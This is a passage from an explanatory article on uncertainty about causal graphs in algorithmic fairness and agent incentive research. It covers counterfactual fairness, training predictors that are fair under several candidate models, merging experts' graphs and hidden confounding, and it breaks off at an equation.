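# Uncertainty over the True Causal Graph in Fairness Research and Agent Incentive Research

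## What is a causal graph, and what can be unknown about it?

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. Its nodes are variables, such as a person's income or a robot's position, and an arrow from one node to another marks a direct causal influence. The graph normally has no cycles, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Behavioural scientists and decision analysts used such diagrams long before computer scientists did, and two areas of AI research now rely heavily on them.

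Researchers in algorithmic fairness use causal graphs to ask whether a decision about a loan, a job or a university place would have been different had the person been of another race or sex. Researchers who study agent incentives use them to ask what an AI system has reason to influence in pursuit of its objective. Both kinds of conclusion hold only if the graph is right, and usually nobody knows whether it is. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) observes that most causal methods for fairness assume access to the true graph. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) says that in research on agents, modellers often just assume the causal model "without much justification".

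### From a diagram to a model

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time, so that it can offer them places in an honours programme. Its records show each student's race, whether they have a job and how many hours a week they study, as well as whether past students graduated. Motivation also matters, but nobody observes it.

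In the simplest graph, job and motivation affect study hours, study hours and motivation affect graduation, and race affects none of these. A richer graph adds an arrow from race to job. To support this arrow, the university could cite national statistics that 25 percent of Asian-American full-time students had jobs, compared with at least 35 percent of students of other races. A sceptic might also add arrows from race directly to study hours and from job directly to graduation.

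An arrow shows that one variable influences another, but not the size or form of the influence. A structural causal model specifies both. It consists of a causal graph, an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. In the university's case, motivation might follow a bell curve, study hours might equal some function of job and motivation plus noise, and a student might graduate whenever a function of study hours and motivation passes a threshold.

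The equations let us calculate the effect of an intervention, which replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into that variable. For example, if the university forbade its students to work, "job" would be fixed at "no", and race would no longer affect it. This differs from observing students who happen not to have jobs. In the sceptic's graph, race affects both whether students have jobs and how many hours they study, so comparing the graduation rates of students with and without jobs would mix the effect of working with the effect of race.

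### Counterfactuals and counterfactual fairness

An intervention changes something for a population, while a counterfactual describes what would have happened to one person, such as a student with a particular history, if one thing had been different. Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps, which *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with nearly the smallest possible model.

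Their scenario borrows from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an auditor wants to know whether the predictions discriminate by nationality. The auditor assumes that nationality N (1 for a local, 0 for an immigrant) affects income I through the equation I = 0.5 + 0.2N + E, where E is noise. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9.

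1. Abduction infers Bob's noise from the facts about him: E = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Action changes the attribute: N becomes 0.
3. Prediction recomputes everything downstream with Bob's own noise: I = 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

So Bob would have had an income of 0.7 as an immigrant. The calculation holds the noise term fixed, because it represents everything about his income that nationality does not explain. If the classifier gives the real Bob a 0.2 probability of fraud, it treats him fairly only if it gives a similarly low probability to an immigrant with an income of 0.7. Often the facts do not determine the exact value of the noise term, so abduction gives a probability distribution over its possible values.

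Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a general criterion. Write A for the protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex that should not unfairly affect a decision), X for the other observed variables and Ŷ for the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′. Here Ŷ(A←a′) means the prediction the person would have received had A been a′. Both sides condition on the same facts, x and a, because both concern the same person.

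The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to build the predictor only from non-descendants of A, the variables that no path of arrows from A can reach. The proof follows the three steps. Abduction gives the same noise on both sides of the equation, action changes only A, and prediction then changes only A's descendants. The non-descendants therefore keep their values, and so does anything computed from them.

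This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A fraud model could use income, which is a descendant of nationality, if income entered only through the combination I − 0.2N. This equals 0.5 + E, so it would be the same for Bob under either nationality. Kusner and colleagues give another example, from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear model, a price that uses both car colour and race is counterfactually fair, because including race lets the regression subtract its influence on colour. The price becomes unfair if race is deleted from the inputs, even though deleting it looks fairer.

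The graph determines which variables the predictor may use and what the university infers about motivation. In the university's simplest graph, nothing is a descendant of race, so the predictor may use any variable. If an arrow from race to job is added, job and study hours both become descendants of race. The predictor may then use only motivation, which the university has to infer from the records using the equations. In the sceptic's graph, race directly affects study hours, so the university would infer a different level of motivation from the same records.

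Fairness in this sense also makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of US law students from a survey of 21,790 of them. A predictor that used every feature had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.873. Two counterfactually fair predictors had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, and the one with the lower error made stronger assumptions about the noise. The experiment took the causal model as given, so these figures show how much accuracy is lost to fairness under that model and are not evidence that the model was correct.

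### Graphs with a decision-maker

Research on incentives uses causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines these as causal graphs in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. The decision has no equation until the agent picks a policy, which is a rule for choosing. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model. When there may be several agents, researchers call the graph a game graph.

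Kenton and colleagues use a mouse. It starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if not. The diagram is a single line:

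direction chosen → position → cheese

By convention, a square represents the decision, a circle the position and a diamond the utility. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right and 0.3 if it goes left, so a mouse that knows these probabilities goes right. It values its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

### Why data rarely settle the graph

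Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph from observations, experiments or both. With observations alone, the main evidence is conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if neither carries information about the other once we know the value of a third.

In the chain A → B → C, where A is any variable and not necessarily a protected attribute, someone who already knows B learns nothing more about C from A. The same is true of the reversed chain, A ← B ← C, and of the fork A ← B → C, in which B causes both A and C. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, attribute this equivalence to Bayes' rule. Since P(A)P(B|A) = P(B)P(A|B), the probabilities that specify any one of these models determine those for the other two, so data that fit one model fit all three equally well.

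In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are unrelated until one learns B, which makes them related. If either skill or connections can win a job offer, learning that someone without connections got the offer is evidence of skill. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among those whose two causes have no link between them. A set of graphs that match in this way is called a Markov equivalence class. Researchers often draw the class as one partially directed graph, in which a link has no arrowhead if its direction differs between graphs in the class.

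The number of possible acyclic graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, according to *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) reports computer counts of 11 classes for three variables and about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ for ten, where the average class contains 3.7 graphs. The largest ten-variable class, in which every variable is linked to every other, contains 10! = 3,628,800 graphs. The counts also imply that only about 7 percent of ten-variable graphs are alone in their class. For the other 93 percent, independence tests would leave the direction of at least one arrow undetermined, however much data anyone collected.

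Other knowledge can settle the direction of some arrows. For example, a person's income at forty cannot affect where they were born, so any arrow between the two must point from birthplace to income. Experiments also help where they are possible, and some algorithms orient more arrows by assuming that the equations or the noise have a particular form.

Even finding the right class requires assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the graph and not a coincidence. Suppose a job makes a student less likely to graduate by cutting into study time, but more likely to graduate by paying the fees. If the two effects cancelled exactly, job and graduation would look unrelated even though the job affects graduation in two ways. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, call faithfulness untestable and argue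 that researchers favour it over equally plausible alternatives by convention, with no shared standard for choosing between assumptions.

One recent test suggests that causal discovery does poorly on messy data. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested discovery methods on data from 2,901 US public firms over 31 quarters. Annotators judged which of 651 pairs, each a corporate action and a financial item, had a direct causal link. The researchers scored each method against these labels, using the settings that best matched them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700 at ranking the items that a given action affects, while lagged correlation scored 0.824. The best method scored 0.579 at ranking the actions that affect a given item, while lagged correlation scored 0.643. The labels are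 themselves uncertain, since the annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct links. Many of the actions were also too rare for any method to detect a small effect. Still, a lot of data about people and institutions has similarly rare events and extreme values.

### Five kinds of uncertainty

"The true graph is unknown" can mean several things, and a method that copes with one of them may be no use against another.

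Most obviously, we may not know which arrows belong in the graph. Race might affect study hours directly or only through jobs, and a job might affect graduation only by reducing study time or in other ways too. Experts can disagree about this in good faith, and the data may fit either view. One response is to train a single predictor to be roughly fair under several candidate causal models, any of which might be true.

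Even if everyone agrees on the arrows, the equations and the noise can still be unknown, and more data may not settle them. Kusner and colleagues point out that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations produce the same distributions. In Bob's case, suppose his noise term E is symmetric around zero, and an immigrant's income is 0.5 − E where the auditor assumed 0.5 + E. The distribution of immigrants' incomes would be the same under both equations, and so would the result of any experiment that assigned nationality at random. But Bob's income as an immigrant would be 0.3 instead of 0.7. Most people would reject the altered model as strange, since whatever makes a local rich would make an immigrant poor, but they would be relying on judgement rather than data.

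Hidden common causes are a third source of trouble. Family wealth might affect both whether a student takes a job and whether the student graduates, and a model that omits wealth will attribute some of its effect to the job. This is hidden confounding, and it comes from leaving wealth out of the model, not from failing to measure it. The university's model can account for motivation, which nobody measures, because it includes motivation as a variable. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes the assumption of no hidden common causes as inevitably violated, since nobody can observe everything. Fairness methods often make this assumption. Chikahara's method, for example, assumes that no two features share an unobserved common cause, which Chikahara notes is standard in that branch of the literature.

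In a causal graph with agents, unlike an ordinary one, it can be unclear which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Without the node shapes, the mouse's diagram could just as well describe a marble that rolls down one of two channels and may or may not hit a switch. Producing a good outcome is not enough to make something an agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, which is optimal for reducing the flow of water but makes no decision. Their test for agents uses experiments on mechanism variables, which determine how each variable depends on its direct causes.

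The choice of variables is also open, and there may be no single correct set. Kenton and colleagues stress that labels such as "decision" and "utility" make sense only relative to that choice. If the mouse's diagram omits the cheese, for example, the mouse's position becomes what it seems to want. A similar issue arises in fairness research. Kusner and colleagues draw one graph with an arrow straight from race to loan default, and a finer one in which the influence runs through employment, which depends on the applicant's qualifications and the employer's prejudice. Both graphs may be true, though only the finer one shows where the unfairness enters, because omitting an intermediate step makes a model coarser rather than wrong, as omitting a common cause would.

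### Ignorance and moral disagreement

These are all questions about how the world works or how to describe it. Disputes over fairness often also involve whether a given causal path is acceptable. Russell and colleagues imagine a strict meritocrat who accepts that race affects study hours but thinks hours studied should count without counterfactual adjustment. The meritocrat and the university can agree on every arrow and equation and still disagree about which predictor is fair. Chikahara allows for the same kind of judgement with "admissible" features, such as a physical test for a physically demanding job, whose use does not count as indirect discrimination.

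Russell and colleagues list this dispute among the reasons for disagreement over "the right causal model", and handle it by adding a model in which the chosen paths do not carry counterfactual changes. This works technically, but it groups a moral disagreement with uncertainty about facts. One can sensibly ask how probable it is that race affects study hours, and a better study might change the answer. It is much less clear what it would mean to give strict meritocracy a 30 percent probability of being correct, and no dataset would change that number.

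Some people dispute that race or sex can be a cause, given that nobody can intervene on them. This dispute is not clearly factual or conceptual. Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "race" as shorthand for several more specific things, some of which experimenters can change, for example by randomising the names on job applications.

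### Which field faces which

Fairness researchers have mostly been uncertain about which arrows belong in the graph, what its equations are, and which variables share hidden common causes. They also face the moral question of which causal paths are unfair. They work from observational data and cannot assign race at random. However, they usually know which variable is the decision, because it is the prediction of a model they built, and so they also know its equation.

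Incentive researchers, by contrast, often treat the causal relationships as known. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires this knowledge, but say the relationships often follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective. Researchers in this field have worried more about which parts of a system count as agents, what those agents pursue, and which variables belong in the diagram. But design doesn't determine every causal relationship. One of the main examples in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts and may shift its users' opinions. Engineers choose what the system is rewarded for, but how a person's opinions respond to a post is an empirical question, just like how a job affects a student's hours of study.

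## Can a predictor be fair under several rival causal models at once?

A university that cannot choose between three causal graphs still needs one predictor to rank its students. Russell and colleagues, who also proposed counterfactual fairness, suggested keeping every candidate model and training a single predictor to be approximately fair in all of them. They did not require exact fairness because requiring it in several models at once tends to rule out every useful predictor.

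### Why exact fairness leaves so little

Suppose a predictor computes wL + cA, where L is a test score and A is a protected attribute equal to 0 or 1. Two experts agree that A affects the score but disagree about how much. Changing a person's A from 0 to 1 raises their score by 10 points in model 1 and by 4 points in model 2. The prediction therefore changes by 10w + c in model 1 and by 4w + c in model 2.

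Exact counterfactual fairness requires both to be zero. Subtracting one from the other gives 6w = 0, so w = 0 and then c = 0. The only predictor of this kind that is fair in both models ignores the score and treats everyone alike.

Russell and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because each extra model adds constraints, and in the limit, when the list covers all possible worlds, only constant predictors satisfy them all. A short list is less restrictive. Suppose A raises another test score, G, by 5 points in model 1 and by 2 in model 2. Then L − 2G is exactly fair in both models, because it changes by 10 − 10 in one and by 4 − 4 in the other. This is possible because the two models give two equations and the predictor now has three coefficients. The predictor may not be sensible, since it lowers people's scores for doing well on G, but it isn't constant. It is also safe to use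 any variable that A doesn't affect in any of the models.

Random noise makes it harder for a predictor to be fair under several models. A predictor built only from motivation is fair in the model that the university used to infer that motivation, but the inferred value may well change under the counterfactuals of another model. If the noise is normally distributed, a person's counterfactual score could be any number. A predictor must ignore the score to give the same answer for all those numbers, so with this kind of noise, two models may be enough to rule out every predictor except constants.

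### A tolerance instead of equality

Russell and colleagues therefore allow the prediction to move a little. Write f(x, a) for the prediction given a person's features x and protected attribute a, and x(A←a′) for the features that the person would have had if A had been a′. In a deterministic model, where the facts about a person fix all their noise terms, the predictor is approximately fair if

|f(x(A←a), a) − f(x(A←a′), a′)| ≤ ε

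for every person and every alternative value a′. If the facts leave the noise terms uncertain, the counterfactual features have a probability distribution, and the condition becomes

P(|f(x(A←a), a) − f(x(A←a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is how far a prediction may move, and δ is the probability with which it may move further. In a deterministic model, setting ε to zero recovers exact counterfactual fairness. In a model with uncertain noise, setting both to zero requires the two predictions to be equal, which is stricter than the original criterion that they only have the same distribution.

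With two experts and one test score, the tolerance requires 10w + c and 4w + c to lie between −ε and ε. These two numbers are 6w apart and the interval is 2ε wide, so a positive w can be at most ε/3. At that maximum, c must be −7w. For example, if ε is 3 points, w can be at most 1, and c must then be −7. With these values, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 3 points in model 1 and lowers it by 3 points in model 2.

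A third expert who put the effect anywhere between 4 and 10 points would change nothing. But one who thought A lowers the score by 2 points would widen the range of effects from 6 points to 12 and halve the largest permitted w, to ε/6. At least with a single score, the limit on w depends on how far apart the most extreme models are, not on how many there are.

### Training the predictor

To find a predictor that is both accurate and approximately fair, Russell and colleagues minimise

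(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{a′≠aᵢ} μⱼ(f, xᵢ, aᵢ, a′).

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, averaged over the n people in the data. The second sums an unfairness penalty μⱼ over all candidate models j, people i and alternative values a′. λ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy.

The obvious penalty would be 1 whenever the prediction moves by more than ε and 0 otherwise. But a penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 gives an optimiser no hint about which way to go, so Russell and colleagues use the size of the excess instead:

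μⱼ = max{0, |f(xᵢ(A←aᵢ), aᵢ) − f(xᵢ(A←a′), a′)| − ε},

where model j supplies the counterfactual features. If the noise is uncertain, they average this quantity over random draws of it. For a predictor that is linear in its weights, the penalty is a convex function of the weights, so with a convex error term an optimiser can find the best solution overall and won't get stuck in a merely local one. (The paper calls the penalty linear in the weights. It isn't, because of the absolute value and the cut-off at zero, but the argument only needs it to be convex.)

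The training algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit each candidate model to the data.
2. Use each fitted model to sample counterfactual features for the people in the data.
3. For each value of λ on a grid, train a predictor by gradient descent on random batches of people and their counterfactuals.
4. Keep the predictor with the smallest λ that meets the tolerance.

The method needs counterfactuals only during training, which is a practical advantage. The finished predictor takes ordinary inputs, so its users never have to infer anyone's motivation.

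Adding up the penalties has a drawback: the total can be the same whether the unfairness is shared between the two models or all of it falls in one. In the two-expert example with w = 1, ε = 1 and c = −7, the prediction moves by 3 in model 1 and by −3 in model 2. This exceeds the tolerance by 2 in each model, for a total of 4. With c = −9, the prediction moves by 1 and by −5, so model 1 is within the tolerance and model 2 exceeds it by 4, and the total is again 4. Only step 4, which checks the tolerance in every model, protects against a lopsided result.

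Chikahara's method uses a partially directed graph and a different fairness criterion, and penalises the largest violation over the candidate adjustment sets (sets of variables to control for when estimating an effect). In the example, this penalty would single out c = −7.

### Is averaging any worse?

Russell and colleagues reject the perhaps more natural approach of giving each model a probability, finding the best fair predictor for each, and averaging the predictors. They object that the averaged prediction may be unfair by an undesirable margin in one model or even in all of them, and that a regulator may want proof that the worst violation across all viable models is small.

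The two experts give a simple test of this. The table lists how much the prediction changes when A goes from 0 to 1, for the same w and different choices of c.

| Choice of predictor | c | Change in model 1 | Change in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly fair in model 1 | −10w | 0 | −6w |
| Exactly fair in model 2 | −4w | 6w | 0 |
| Equal average of the two | −7w | 3w | −3w |
| Average with 90 percent on model 2 | −4.6w | 5.4w | −0.6w |

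Averaging two fair predictors has produced one that is fair in neither model, as Russell and colleagues warned. The equal average has c = −7w, which is also the value the tolerance requires at its limit. For a given w, this c minimises the larger of the two violations, at 3w. The averaged and constrained predictors differ in w. If ε is 3 points and w = 2 is best for accuracy alone, the averaged predictor is off by 6 points in each model, while the constrained predictor has to reduce w to 1 and is off by 3. Averaging therefore corrects for A sensibly here, but it doesn't limit the unfairness that remains.

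The two approaches differ more when the probabilities are unequal. Giving model 2 a probability of 90 percent leaves a violation of 5.4w in model 1. Someone who is 90 percent sure of model 2 might accept that, but it is bad for a regulator who cares about the worst case. The second objection therefore depends on what regulators require, and Russell and colleagues don't name a regulation that requires limiting the worst case.

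Averaging is also harmless if each predictor meets the tolerance in every model, because the average of changes no larger than ε is no larger than ε. But if each predictor is fair only in its own model, their average may exceed the tolerance.

Russell and colleagues suggest using probabilities when the graph is known but its parameters are not, since there may then be too many models to list. They would average the unfairness over the models rather than average the predictors. They left this to future work, and it could give a more lopsided result than averaging the predictors, which they reject. With 90 percent on model 2 and no tolerance, c = −4w gives the smallest expected violation (0.1 × 6w = 0.6w, against 1.08w for the averaged predictor). That predictor is perfectly fair in model 2 but off by 6w in the other model.

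Averaging still has defenders in neighbouring fields. *CausalGuard* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates treatment effects when the graph is unknown. It generates candidate graphs with the help of a language model, weights them largely by how well they fit the data, averages the resulting estimates and puts an interval around the average. The interval is guaranteed to contain the averaged quantity at least 90 percent of the time. Linking that quantity to the true effect takes further assumptions, including that the weights concentrate on valid ways of adjusting for confounding. This resembles the complaint of 2017, since a guarantee about a mixture of models needn't hold for any model in it.

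### The law school and COMPAS experiments

Russell and colleagues tried their method on two datasets, although they promise three in their introduction. One was a survey of students at 163 US law schools, which Kusner and colleagues had already used. Russell and colleagues kept only the black and white students and predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores.

In both candidate models, race affects earlier grades, exam scores and first-year grades. One model gives each of these its own independent noise, and the other adds a hidden factor, "knowledge", that affects all three. The models therefore differ in what besides race influences these variables, which is a milder disagreement than the university's dispute over arrows.

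The researchers trained on a random 80 percent of the students, tested on the rest and averaged five runs. For each ε and δ they chose the smallest λ, on a grid from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁰, at which the tolerance held for 95 percent of individuals in both models. Their curves compare the resulting predictor with a constant one and with an unfair one trained at λ = 0. The fair predictor's error rises steadily as ε shrinks, and changing δ shifts the trade-off further.

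The other dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica and covered defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would reoffend. The inputs included age, race, juvenile and adult criminal records, and COMPAS, a commercial score meant to measure the same risk. Both candidate models contain two hidden factors, juvenile criminality and adult criminality, but only one model has arrows from the criminal record to the COMPAS score.

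Russell and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network using the same split and 95 percent rule. Even at small δ, both clearly beat the constant predictor and approached the accuracy of the unfair predictors as ε grew. The neural network benefited more from a larger δ, although logistic regression matched it once ε reached 0.13 and δ reached 0.5.

These curves show that useful predictors exist between the constant one and the unfair one, but the guarantee behind them is looser than the definition. The 95 percent rule exempts one person in twenty, although the definition covers everyone. At δ = 0.5, a person can count as fairly treated even if there is an even chance that their prediction would move by more than ε.

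The experiments also omit an obvious comparison, which is to train a predictor to be fair in one model and measure how unfair it is in the other. With the two experts, such a predictor would be off by 6w, twice as much as the average. Without the equivalent figures for real data, it is hard to tell how much protection the second model added.

### Where does the list of models come from?

NIPS 2017 published its three reviews of Russell and colleagues' paper. Reviewer 1 called the idea an important theoretical advance but worried that the counterfactuals would depend heavily on how the researchers modelled the unobserved variables. The reviewer also asked for tests with many more causal worlds. Reviewer 3 complained that the paper didn't address how to weigh the models and that it offered no baseline strategy for comparison.

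The paper claims to learn a fair predictor without knowing the true causal model, but it needs a finite list of candidate models. Reviewer 2, who was the hardest to satisfy, asked how anyone would get such a list. Each candidate must include equations and noise distributions as well as arrows. According to the review, the authors replied that the models "may come from expert knowledge or causal discovery algorithms", and named two such algorithms, PC and FCI. The reviewer found this somewhat misleading because discovery algorithms almost never find a unique graph, and even when they do, they don't supply the equations needed to calculate a counterfactual.

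The reviewer was right about discovery algorithms, but "fully specified" overstates what a user must know in advance. The algorithm's first step estimates the coefficients from data, so the user supplies only the arrows and the general form of the equations. Valério and colleagues later did much the same with graphs from a discovery algorithm, by assuming that every equation was linear. The user still has to guess the form of the equations, though, and often no data can test that guess.

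Ricardo Silva, one of the four authors, later illustrated how much the data leave undetermined. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) considers a score X that follows a bell curve in each of two groups. Suppose the curve has mean 0 and variance 1 in both, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's score and the score they would have had in the other group. Among people who scored x, the score in the other group would have mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². No experiment can reveal ρ, because nobody has both scores.

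Each value of ρ gives a different candidate model, and they all fit the data equally well. If ρ = 1, everyone would have had the same score in the other group, and the predictor wX is perfectly fair. If ρ = −1, a score of x would have been −x in the other group, much as in the odd alternative equation for Bob's income, so the prediction changes by 2w|x|. Since x can be arbitrarily large, w would have to be zero to keep this change within ε for everyone. Under the 95 percent rule, w can be as large as about a quarter of ε, because 95 percent of people have scores between −1.96 and 1.96.

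Two models are a very small sample of such a family. Silva now describes the 2017 paper as an "early but primitive example" of partial identification, which means finding the full range of answers consistent with the data. Silva considers later work by Wu and colleagues (2019) far more interesting.

The list may also omit the true causal model. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) gives the example of a fitted model that misses a real influence of the protected attribute because a group has few members in the data. Several models fitted to the same data might all miss that influence, and a predictor could then pass every check and still be unfair. One response is to rely less on explicit models. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) relaxes the assumptions about the causal model by treating the task as a minimax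 game, in which one part of the system minimises a quantity that another part maximises.

### Merging the experts' models

A decision-maker who does have several experts could also combine their models before making predictions. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, treat every possible arrow as a yes-or-no question on which each expert votes. The experts needn't consider fairness, because the decision-maker names the protected attributes and makes sure that the result is fair.

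Majority voting on arrows can produce a cycle even with three variables. Suppose one expert believes that income affects health and health affects education, another that health affects education and education affects income, and a third that education affects income and income affects health. Each expert's graph is acyclic, but each arrow gets two votes out of three, so the majority graph is a cycle. Bradley, Dietrich and List proved in 2014 that, with three or more variables, no voting rule can accept every combination of acyclic graphs, always return an acyclic graph, decide each arrow only by the votes on that arrow without favouring yes or no, and avoid always copying one expert.

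Zennaro and Ivanovska drop the requirement that an arrow's inclusion depend only on the votes on that arrow. Starting with the arrows nearest the prediction and working outward, they add each one that wins its vote unless it would complete a cycle. To make the result fair, they delete the protected attribute and all its descendants. They can do this before or after the vote, and the order matters a great deal.

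In their example, two professors, Alice and Bob, each draw a causal graph for choosing PhD students. Both think that gender affects job experience and that the department in which a candidate took a master's degree affects the final mark. Only Alice thinks that gender also affects the department. Both professors must vote for an arrow for it to be accepted.

If the deletion comes first, Alice's graph loses gender, job experience, department and mark, and only the cover letter remains as an input after the vote. If the vote comes first, Alice's arrow from gender to department does not pass, so the predictor can use the department, the mark and the cover letter. Zennaro and Ivanovska describe deleting first as prudent and voting first as a compromise.

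The two orders also give different guarantees. If the deletion comes first, gender affects none of the remaining inputs in any expert's model, so the predictor is exactly fair in all of them. If the vote comes first, the predictor is fair in the merged graph, which neither professor drew. In Alice's model, gender still affects two of its three inputs, so Alice would regard it as unfair, and nothing limits how unfair it could be.

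The vote decides only which arrows the combined graph has. Merging the equations is harder, since the experts may use different functions with different inputs. Zennaro and Ivanovska's *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) does not merge them. Instead, each expert's model makes its own prediction from the permitted inputs, using random sampling to average over the possible values of everything else. The decision-maker then averages the experts' predictions. If the deletion came first, this averaging is harmless, because each prediction is already fair in every model.

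They test this, taking the vote first, on two applicants who differ only in gender. With all the inputs, Alice's model scores the woman at 4.720 and the man at 2.720, while Bob's scores them at 3.340 and 2.840. With only the permitted inputs, Alice's model gives both applicants 3.022 and Bob's gives both 2.312.

This is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because any predictor that ignores gender would give these two otherwise identical applicants equal scores. A counterfactual in Alice's model would change more than gender, since the same woman, had she been a man, might have come from a different department and had a different mark. Zennaro and Ivanovska say they invented the equations purely for illustration, and they tested the method only on this toy case.

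Merging and constraining also give very different results for the original two experts. Both experts draw an arrow from A to the test score, so both orders of merging delete the score and leave nothing to predict with. It doesn't matter whether the effect is 10 points or 4, because the vote is only about arrows. Russell and colleagues' method would keep the score with a weight of up to ε/3, but it gives only approximate fairness, even when exact fairness is possible, unless the user sets ε to zero.

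### Refusing to merge, and counting models

Some researchers doubt that rival models should be reconciled. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) argues that a causal model can represent a person's worldview, and that merging worldviews treats real disagreement as noise. He simulated two loan officers whose models of the German Credit dataset differed only by an arrow from gender to credit risk. The models ranked 300 applicants about equally well, scoring 0.563 and 0.555 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but their decisions differed for 65 of them. The model with the arrow approved 24 percent of women and 83.3 percent of men, while the model without it approved 43.8 percent of women and 60.8 percent of men.

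Neither model predicted much better than chance, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one, but the choice mattered a lot to the applicants. Álvarez names Russell and colleagues as a good example of consolidating everything into one model. That description fits Zennaro and Ivanovska's voting better, because Russell and colleagues keep all the models and combine only the fairness constraints that each places on the predictor. A bank must still grant or refuse each loan, however many worldviews there are.

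Other recent work keeps the separate models but doesn't require satisfying all of them. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) study recourse, which means advising a rejected applicant on what to change to get approved. In their mortgage example, the data fit both a graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

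Sometimes no action works under every graph, so Li and colleagues also try requiring success only on graphs that carry a given share of the total weight. They check success on each graph instead of averaging the outputs, because in an average a large margin on one graph could make up for failures on others. In a deliberately difficult case with 20 graphs, they could help all 100 applicants when they required 60 percent of the weight, 95 at 80 percent and 38 at 90 percent.

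The same rule would work badly for fairness. Suppose model 2 has 90 percent of the weight and the rule requires 80 percent. The two experts' predictor could then use c = −4w with any w. It would pass because it is perfectly fair in model 2, but its unfairness in model 1, 6w, could be arbitrarily large.

Li and colleagues found that relaxing the requirement had a drawback in recourse too. They ran simulations with a chain of 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs. When advice had to work on every graph, 341 of 1,000 people received advice, and it worked for 251 of them under the true model. When it had to work on only 80 percent of the graphs, 436 people received advice, but it worked for only 184. The advice for all 436 had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but the rule let an action fail on four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of them.

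## How much can hidden common causes undermine a fairness guarantee?

Suppose a law school's causal model leaves out family wealth, which helps applicants get both better college grades and higher admission test scores. Russell and colleagues would add a second candidate model that includes wealth, but that model must specify how strong wealth's influence is. As with the correlation ρ in Silva's example, the data often can't determine this strength, so no finite list of models covers every possibility.

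*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) uses sensitivity analysis to calculate how unfair a predictor could be at each strength of hidden confounding, and leaves experts to judge which strengths are plausible.

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) traces the idea to work by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues in 1959, when scientists were arguing about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose smokers get cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a sceptic blames a hidden factor that both leads people to smoke and gives them cancer. If smoking were harmless, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Experts can judge whether such a factor is likely to exist even though nobody has measured it. Rosenbaum later turned the argument into an explicit statistical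 method, in which the analyst assumes a strength for the hidden factor, estimates the effect, and raises the assumed strength until the effect can no longer be distinguished from zero.

### Measuring the damage from correlated noise

Kilbertus and colleagues, who include Kusner and Silva from the original work on counterfactual fairness, return to the law school data and again predict first-year grades, Y. Race A affects college grades G, and both affect the admission test score L:

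G = f(A) + E_G
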